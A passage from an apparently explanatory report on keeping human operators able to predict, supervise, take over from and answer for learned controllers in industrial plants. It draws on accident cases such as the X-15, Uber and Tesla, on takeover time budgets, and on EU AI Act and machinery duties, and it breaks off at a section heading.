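Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they had little time to learn. Half of the Ms. Pac-Man participants finished within about 14 minutes, and the grid-world study typically took 25 minutes. Operators spend longer than that with a controller in a single shift. They also know the process, so they can reject some wrong predictions, such as those that would violate the water balance.

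Operators could still do worse than the game players. A plant controller may use dozens of inputs, serious faults may appear once a year, and the person watching may be tired. Their knowledge of the process can also mislead them, as it did with the draw of twelve litres per second in the half-day exercise.

Some studies use settings closer to a control room. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants in four groups of 23, one of which had AI support. The participants' average age was 25, and most were master's students in chemical engineering. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar simulator, in which a learned system suggested the exact value to set by hand. Both studies are mainly about how well people respond to alarms. A good recommendation can improve that response even if nobody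 could have predicted the recommendation.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for power-grid operators who receive advice from a neural network. The test records how long operators take, how much they change on the grid, how far equipment exceeds its limits, their heart rate and their answers to a trust questionnaire. The paper reports results from one pilot participant.

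A decisive experiment would test working operators on a realistic simulator running one specific version of a learned controller. It would randomly assign them to receive general teaching, practice with the controller, both or neither. Groups with less training on the controller would spend the remaining time on other plant topics, so that all four groups trained for the same length of time.

The operators would then predict commands in 40 situations they had not seen during training. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also tests predictions in new settings, which prevents people from succeeding by memory alone. As in the half-day exercise, some situations would lie outside the controller's training range. The operators would state their confidence in each prediction and repeat the test after six months and after an update.

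The number of operators needed depends on how much their scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 percentage points and a gain of 10 points would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect of either kind of training at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 10² ≈ 11.3

That means 12 operators per group, or 48 in all. Testing whether general teaching helps more when operators also practise would require about four times as many operators to detect a difference of the same size. Few plants have that many, so several plants would have to take part, using the same simulator and controller. If the trained groups predicted no better than the untrained one, deployers would have little reason to rely on either kind of training for safety.

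## Can operators notice a failure and take over in time?

An operator who cannot predict a controller may still prevent harm by noticing that something has gone wrong and taking over. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest cases and have little chance to practise for them, because the automation handles everything else.

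Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also struggle to judge whether the automation is working properly, since engineers install it because it does the job better than a person.

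An operator who takes over from the automation needs manual skill to steady the process, knowledge to find the fault, and an up-to-date picture of the plant. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so taking over demands more skill than normal operation.

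### How a controller can hide a growing fault

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. Suppose the tank's inlet can deliver at most 13 litres per second and users draw a steady 3 litres per second. A leak starts and grows by 1 litre per second every hour. If the inflow stayed at 3 litres per second, the level would fall to the low-level alarm at 1.70 m after about 35 minutes. The leak would then be about 0.6 litres per second, and the operator could easily refill the tank by opening the valve further.

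A controller that compensates for the leak keeps opening the valve and holds the level at 2.00 m for ten hours. By then the valve is fully open, so the level starts to fall. The alarm sounds 35 minutes later, when the leak is 10.6 litres per second. In both cases the tank would run dry about 55 minutes after the alarm if nobody acted. But with the compensating controller, the operator has no spare inflow left and can only cut off users or find the leak.

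The integral term in a PI loop would also mask the leak, but a learned controller may mask it better. A PI loop controls one valve, and operators may notice that the valve is wide open at moderate demand. A policy that controls three inlets could open each a little further, so that no single reading looks odd.

Operators could see the problem earlier if the screen showed the spare inflow, meaning how much more the controller can increase the inflow. After five hours, the spare inflow has fallen from ten litres per second to five, although the level has not changed. An alarm at that point would give operators another five hours before the valve reaches its limit. Heavy demand also uses up spare inflow, so the alarm would have to account for the metered draw.

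### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its only fatal accident, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

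#### How the controller adjusted itself

Only the third of the three X-15s had this system, the Honeywell MH-96. It compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast it should have been, and multiplied the difference by a gain to get a correction. Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own gain. In thin air, a control surface has to move further to have the same effect, so the best gain changes during a flight.

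Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how the MH-96 set its gains. It filtered its own output to pick out oscillations at around half a cycle per second, where it was likely to become unstable, and calculated:

y = size of the filtered output − threshold

If y was positive, the MH-96 lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it. This kept each gain as high as possible without causing noticeable oscillation.

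High gain makes the response quick but leaves little stability margin. In a simplified loop, each correction leaves an error of (1 − gain) times the previous one. A gain of 0.9 reduces an error of 10 degrees per second to 1, while a gain of 2 turns it into −10, then 10 again, and the error keeps oscillating.

Like an adaptive learned controller, the MH-96 flew the aircraft with numbers that nobody had chosen and that kept changing. It was not a learned controller in the usual sense, because engineers wrote the rule that adjusted those numbers. It generally worked well, and pilots rated the third X-15 about as highly as the other two or higher, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

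Near the top of a flight, small thrusters turned the aircraft because there was too little air for the control surfaces to work. The MH-96 switched the thrusters on and off automatically. The pilot used a stick on the right for both thrusters and surfaces, and a stick on the left to control the thrusters directly.

#### Less than five minutes

On this flight, the right wingtip carried an experiment with a motor-driven probe, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. A minute after launch, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The table follows the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

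| Minutes and seconds after launch | In the aircraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing starts at about 90,000 feet | Data from the aircraft become erratic, and its altitude and speed disagree with radar |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights, and does so again at 1:51 | The flight controller acknowledges |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right | A team member reports that the pilot has a control problem |
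| About 2:20 | Adams reports losing the dampers that steady pitch and roll | The flight controller acknowledges, then says he is on heading and looking good |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to the left stick | At 3:18, the flight controller says he is in "real good shape" |
| 3:32 | Adams says control seems "squirrelly" | |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin | The flight controller asks him to see to the experiment and camera |
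| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive | |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth | |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up | |

When the computer malfunctioned, Adams had warning lights but no reliable backup instruments for high altitude. At 1:27, he had also switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues find evidence that, after changing sticks, he responded to the display as if it were in its normal mode. He did not correct the drift, and he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96, which he was supposed to do when using the left stick. They say an extremely high workload affected how he managed the malfunctions.

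The ground crew had several signs of trouble within two minutes of launch, yet the flight controller kept reassuring the pilot, Adams. The control room apparently had no heading indicator. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended installing one, and that NASA later added a display of the aircraft's attitude and heading. When the flight controller told Adams he was on heading, the controller was probably describing the aircraft's path, although its nose was pointing elsewhere.

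In the dive, the MH-96 moved the control surfaces to the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the resulting loads broke up the aircraft within 17 seconds. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it when Adams changed sticks would probably have prevented the oscillation.

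#### Two explanations

Dydek and colleagues at MIT and Boeing focus on the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and went into a spin, and the controller's gains began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered. They conclude that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

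That conclusion is too strong. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they had to assume a failure that could have caused the disturbance. In their simulation, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive and the aircraft never left the spin, although the real aircraft did. Their simulated pilot was a PID loop that followed the planned path, so it could not misread a display or forget a switch. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, where they examine how the controller and the aircraft might have interacted to cause the crash.

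In NASA's reassessment, Barshi and colleagues give more weight to what happened before the spin. They report that management did not require environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because it did not consider the equipment critical to flight. The aircraft's design and the ground crew then failed to alert Adams to possible control problems and false data. They conclude that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments, although the accident board and others had speculated that he was prone to it.

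In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also examined the control system, using reconstructed flight data and simulations. They attribute the accident to interactions between failing systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface.

In both accounts, the MH-96 helped to destroy the aircraft, but NASA's is more useful for planning a takeover. Once the oscillation began, Adams had 17 seconds in an inverted dive to identify the cause and switch off the controller. The ground crew had about two minutes between the end of the wing-rocking manoeuvre and the report of a spin.

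### Wrong decisions in an air separation plant

A slow process gives people more time to act, but failures also take longer to become noticeable. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) studies a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and supplies oxygen to a steelworks. When the steelworks' demand for oxygen changes, a model predictive controller adjusts the plant's output while an operator supervises.

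The controller once caused a six-hour accident. After an instrument engineer calibrated a sensor, it read about 2.6% too low. The controller relied heavily on that sensor, so it began making wrong changes. The operators did not recognise the strange behaviour and left the controller running until an alarm sounded. They then took over, but their manual control was slow and inefficient, and the process got worse until it passed the point where production has to stop.

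Yang and colleagues built a training system, the shadow operator, around a similar controller. It can demonstrate a change of output, share the controls with a trainee, give advice, or take over when the trainee gets into difficulty. As a "troublemaker", it deliberately makes wrong decisions, such as aiming for wrong targets, moving the valves in an uncoordinated way or using false measurements.

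Yang and colleagues tested the system with two novices of similar skill, chosen from a group of five. One trained with the shadow operator and the other with the plant's chief operator. Both then supervised three changes of output in which the controller made wrong decisions. Each takeover came at least 114 seconds after the controller went wrong, a delay the researchers attribute to the plant's slow response. The novice trained by the shadow operator took over earlier and scored higher on the tasks.

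Only one person was trained with each method, so the difference could reflect the two people. The novice who took over earlier also had more experience with this controller. The troublemaker was off while the researchers tracked the novices' manual skill, and they do not describe any practice with the troublemaker before the final test. Familiarity with the controller's normal behaviour may therefore explain the earlier takeover at least as well as practice with failures. The controller was an MPC, so the test does not show whether a learned controller would be harder to judge.

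The delay is probably a better guide than the difference between the novices, although it would be shorter in a plant that responds faster. The novices knew that their task was to catch wrong decisions, and nine of the troublemaker's ten modes were abnormal. In ordinary work, an operator may go months without seeing a wrong decision. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of accidents in which 40% of the human errors were failures to act and another 31% were delays.

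### Complacency and practice with failures

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well. Letting people experience failures during training could counter it, an idea Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied in 2008. An experiment with a simulated process plant suggests the effect may be limited.

In that experiment, forty people trained for three hours on a system with six levels of automation. During training, the automation was completely reliable for some participants and 50% reliable for the others. They then operated the plant for two and a half hours with automation that was either completely reliable or 60% reliable.

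Participants' earlier experience of failures had no strong effect on their performance or complacency. The automation's reliability during the test mattered more. Participants performed worse and were less confident in themselves when reliability was low, and were complacent when it was high. Most participants rarely changed the level of automation. They typically chose one that handled most tasks but left them the final decision.

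A plant controller that fails once a year will seem completely reliable on almost every shift, and complacency appeared under that condition. A single training day with failures is therefore unlikely to keep operators alert for the rest of the year. Deployers could repeat the exercise regularly in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against making the real system fail more often to hold operators' attention, because operators would stop trusting it.

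Bainbridge also points out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Trainers should therefore teach responses to specific faults and also general ways of solving problems, such as comparing the tank's two gauges whenever the inflow looks strange.

### Taking over too early

Taking over early does not always help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. The robot was likely to get stuck or waste time at certain points. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new destination, and the researchers then simulated how much of the tunnel it explored afterwards.

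| | Novices | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they intervened | Earliest | Later | Later |
| Area explored, compared with the robot alone | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced people gave it time to free itself and then sent it in a more useful direction. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. The novices were as confident as the experienced group, although eight of the 27 participants did not give complete confidence ratings.

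These results are tentative. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Each simulation also stopped as soon as the participant intervened, so nobody could learn from the result.

Waiting to intervene was fairly safe with the robot because getting stuck only wasted time. In the air separation plant, a wrong decision did more damage the longer it continued. A deployer needs to know which case is closer to its own process before telling operators when to intervene. Most participants also wanted the robot to ask for help, but a controller can do that only when it detects its own difficulty, and the controller in Nanjing had no indication that its sensor was wrong.

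### Keeping manual skill

Operators who notice a failure in time still have to control the process. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new target smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Manual skill declines without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator also cannot easily tell during a takeover whether the process is swinging because of a fault or their own corrections.

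Manual control can be intense. Raising oxygen output by 5% in the Nanjing plant takes 80 to 100 actions in 20 minutes, or one every 12 to 15 seconds. The two novices' scores did not level off until the 22nd of 27 examinations. Over the last six, the novice trained by the shadow operator averaged 91.7 out of 100 and the other 85.3.

The slow manual response in the Nanjing accident is consistent with loss of skill, but the operators may never have been highly skilled at the task. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the operators had recently practised manual control. Their learning curves show how long it can take to acquire the skill, but not how quickly people lose it.

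Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. On the tank, 15 minutes of manual control in an eight-hour shift would take up about 3% of the time and give someone who works 200 shifts a year 50 hours of practice. Most of that practice would be in ordinary conditions, so the crews would still need a simulator to practise handling faults. Plants where manual control is too risky or expensive would have to rely on simulators for all their practice. Bainbridge accepts a very simple simulator for teaching the basic behaviour of a process, but wants a realistic one for training fast reactions.

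New staff need the most practice. The first operators to supervise a controller have often run the process by hand, as at the distillation column in Japan. People who join later will not have that experience unless the deployer provides it. Bainbridge therefore argues that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

### A time budget for takeover

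A deployer can check whether a takeover is realistic by adding up the steps:

time left = time until damage − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the process to respond)

The last term can be large. In one training run at the Nanjing plant, a trainee made a mistake and handed control to the shadow operator. An important reading kept rising for a while even though the shadow operator was making the right moves. The term is close to zero for the tank, which responds almost at once.

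Suppose diagnosing a fault in the tank takes three minutes and closing the valve takes one. The level starts at 2.00 m, and the operator must act before it reaches 3.00 m. The plant's high-level switch should close the inlet just below 3.00 m, but the budget shows whether the operator can act before the plant depends on the switch. The table compares an operator who checks the screen every ten minutes, and has just looked away when the fault starts, with one who has an alarm at 2.30 m.

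| Excess inflow (litres per second) | Minutes until 3.00 m | Time left without an alarm | Time left with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 2.7 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 5 | 6.7 | −7.3 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 10, with the valve fully open | 3.3 | −10.7 minutes | −1.7 minutes |

A small positive margin is not enough, because takeover times vary. With an excess of five litres per second and an alarm, the operator needs six minutes on average and has 6.7 minutes. If takeover times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute, about a quarter of takeovers will be too late. Deployers should measure takeover times in unannounced drills, including some at night, and plan for the slow ones.

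*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of people who supervise automated vessels, which give some idea of realistic takeover times. Early experiments on inland vessels suggest that takeovers are likely to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. On merchant ships, surveys suggest that responding and understanding the situation can take minutes, partly because people may have to walk to the controls. In another experiment, whether people had, for example, 20 seconds or 60 made a material difference to the outcome. People also performed worse when supervising three vessels instead of one.

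A deployer that asks one operator to watch several learned controllers needs to allow time for simultaneous failures, because a weather change or a bad software update could affect all the controllers at once. If five tanks raise alarms together and each needs four minutes of attention, the operator finishes the last one after 20 minutes.

### When there is not enough time

A negative result means the operator cannot be the main protection against that failure. The deployer may be able to change this by giving the operator earlier warning. An alarm that compares inflow with the metered draw could sound after 30 seconds, before the level has risen much. This would leave about 2.2 minutes for an excess of five litres per second, but the operator would still be more than a minute late for an excess of ten.

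Operators can also act before they know the cause. If they close the valve as soon as the 2.30 m alarm sounds and diagnose the fault afterwards, they need only two minutes, and they have that long even when the valve is fully open. They need clear permission to do this, or they may hesitate, as the operators in Japan did when they phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. Closing the valve also sets a new time limit, because users will eventually empty the tank.

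The deployer can also slow the process down. If the deployer limits the inlet to eight litres per second, the excess cannot be more than five while users draw three. However, the controller can then no longer meet very heavy demand. A larger tank would give operators more time without that restriction, but would cost more to build.

On a ship, a short automatic manoeuvre can give people time to understand the situation, provided that the automatic choice is safe. Christensen and colleagues tested a system in which a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, either chooses a cautious course from a set of safe options or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override it at any moment with a joystick.

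According to Bainbridge, the right response depends on how quickly a failure develops. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is acceptable. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built. A deployer considering a learned controller can usually leave conventional automation in charge instead.

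## Who answers for what the controller does?

It makes little sense to blame an operator for a failure that left no time to take over. But other people trained the controller, bought it and set its limits, and after an accident people will ask which of them should explain what happened, pay for the damage or face punishment.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the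 manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

According to Matthias, learning prevents this handover. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. By the same reasoning, no manual could have described this behaviour, so the building's owner never gained control over it either.

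Matthias argues that statistics do not close the responsibility gap, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by a particular lift. Supervision does not close it either if the machine works too fast for people or has information they lack. He also thinks society cannot give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work.

The argument fits adaptive controllers best. Matthias describes reinforcement learning as continuing in use, but most learned controllers are frozen, so engineers can test them before deployment, though not in every situation. The claim about simpler machines also fails for the tank, where a PI loop already works. A deployer who replaces that loop with a learned controller does so by choice and can give reasons.

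Who is responsible for a controller's mistake depends largely on whether responsibility requires foreseeing the particular mistake or only the kind of mistake. A plant manager who sends an untrained fitter to work on the tank's inlet cannot predict which bolt the fitter will leave loose, but nobody would excuse the manager for that reason. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

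The gap is also narrower for compensation than for punishment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the ability to act otherwise.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn it into two necessary conditions that designers of any autonomous system can work towards.

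The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. These reasons may come from the operator, the designer or a legislator. A fire hydrant's draw on the tank matters more than a draw for production, so a controller that treats them alike may fail the condition.

A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A tank controller could appear to respond to demand while responding only to the clock. Engineers could check this by moving the morning draw by an hour in the simulator and seeing whether the controller follows it.

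The tracing condition concerns people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must:

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold him or her to account for those effects.

The same person has to know the controller's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the vendor's engineer knows that the tank's policy has never been exposed to a draw above five litres per second, but assumes that the plant will decide when to use the policy. The shift supervisor accepts responsibility for the tank but believes that the controller can handle any draw. Neither of them meets both requirements.

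People can also be responsible for what they did or failed to do earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. If the manual switch turns out not to work in an emergency, the operator may be responsible for skipping a test, or the designers for providing no way to test it.

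On this account, unlike the advice-only view, a controller can be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each command. A person's presence is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence the result. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to dual-mode driving systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

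The conditions leave hard decisions open, including whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Meeting the conditions does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully still controls it. The conditions also cannot fill a responsibility gap after an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Matthias that such a gap exists if nobody met the tracing condition, and they propose training people and assigning duties before the system goes into use.

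### Blame on the nearest operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a person who serves as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The control room had no direct reading of a critical water level, and the tank the operators used to infer it stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. The press nevertheless blamed human error in its headlines.

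The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. US news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus, the manufacturer, already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish's counter-example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction had been their patients' pain. Elish expects crumple zones mainly where an accident attracts immediate publicity and a visible operator had some chance to act.

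Elish chose these cases because they illustrate the idea well, so they do not show how common the pattern is. She studied cultural perceptions of blame, mostly in US news coverage, rather than legal findings. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots did make mistakes, but she disputes the habit of ending the inquiry there.

### Two driving cases

#### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary. Video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault.

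Elish draws on the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which described two problems with the software. First, the system for detecting and classifying objects failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. This was the learned part, since developers normally train such systems on examples. Second, people had decided to disable the modified Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the collision, while Uber's software was driving.

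In its 2019 final report, the NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with the victim's relatives. In 2023, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

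The person nearest the controls was therefore the one punished, as one would expect from Elish's account. But the operator did have a duty to watch the road, and the NTSB found that she was not doing so. An operator can deserve some of the blame and still serve as a crumple zone, absorbing blame that others should share.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility differently in August 2025, in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her friend Dillon Angulo.

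Autopilot used neural networks to recognise lanes and objects in camera images. The alleged defects listed in Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) mostly concerned engineers' choices about the system around those networks.

| Alleged defect | Type of function |
|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it | A restriction that engineers could have written using the car's location |
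| The car did too little to make drivers pay attention | A steering-wheel sensor and fixed rules for warnings |
| Automatic braking responded only to objects in the car's lane | A design limit on a function that also depends on recognising objects |

Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without crossing traffic. If a driver ignored too many warnings to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

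Tesla blamed the driver alone. It argued that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also warned that such verdicts would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features.

The jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). According to Hoodline (2026), the jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed about $43 million of the compensation and all of the punitive damages, about $243 million in total, even though the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. McGee had settled separately with the Benavides family.

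The $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Curley reported the plaintiffs' response in September (*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Curley reported that Tesla was asking the court to vacate the award (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

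Even if the verdict stands, it will be weak evidence about industrial plants. It applies Florida law to a consumer product, and Fortune (2025) notes that many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial. But the verdict exposes a problem with the idea that a manual transfers control. Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on such roads, yet the jury still held the company partly responsible for a car that let them do so. A vendor who states an operating envelope but lets the controller run outside it without warning could face the same argument.

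A deployer whose logs show 23 ignored warnings from one control desk knows that the warnings are not working. If it changes nothing, it will struggle to blame the next failure entirely on the operator.

### What EU law requires

Courts usually divide responsibility after an accident, but the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also assigns duties beforehand. It distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally.

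In the Act, "operator" means any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. The Act has no special name for the person at the control desk, who appears as someone to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight.

#### Scope and dates

The main duties apply to high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned interlock on a public water tank would probably qualify, but a controller that only schedules pumps to save electricity probably would not, unless its failure could endanger people or property. Chemical production is not listed, but a learned safety component there may still fall under product rules. Aircraft and cars have their own EU approval rules, so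 most high-risk duties do not apply to them directly.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

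| Article | Who must act | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 13, instructions for use | Provider | State the intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, input requirements, planned changes, oversight measures and how to read the logs |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Enable people to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system safely |
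| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and keep logs |

Article 13 calls for a new kind of manual. The manual cannot list everything a learned controller will do, as Matthias's argument requires, but it can describe the conditions in which the provider has tested the controller and what is known to make it fail. That gives the deployer enough information to decide whether to use the controller.

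Under Article 26, a deployer who has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. A deployer whose logs are stored on the vendor's servers should therefore secure access to them by contract.

A deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the original assessment did not foresee. A plant that retrains a purchased policy on its own data should check whether it is taking on the provider's duties.

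Article 4, on AI literacy, applies beyond high-risk systems. Its original version, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who deal with AI know enough about it. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such training. Deployers need to check the amended text for their current duty, because summaries written before July 2026 may be out of date. Article 26 separately requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

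#### Machinery that changes itself

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through learning. If a machine-learning component with such behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

These control systems must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. A log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes made during learning, if those changes could create a hazard.

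These rules clearly cover an adaptive controller that performs a safety function. It is less clear whether they cover a frozen controller, which no longer evolves. The rules apply only to machinery and related products, so they may cover a pump but not the tank beside it.

#### Who pays

Neither law determines who compensates the victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. An injured person would therefore not need to show that anyone could have predicted the controller's exact action. The Directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a plant that loses a day's production has to rely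 on its contracts and insurance.

### What deployers must be able to do

A deployer can meet these expectations only if it has information from the vendor and control over its own plant.

#### Obtaining the operating envelope

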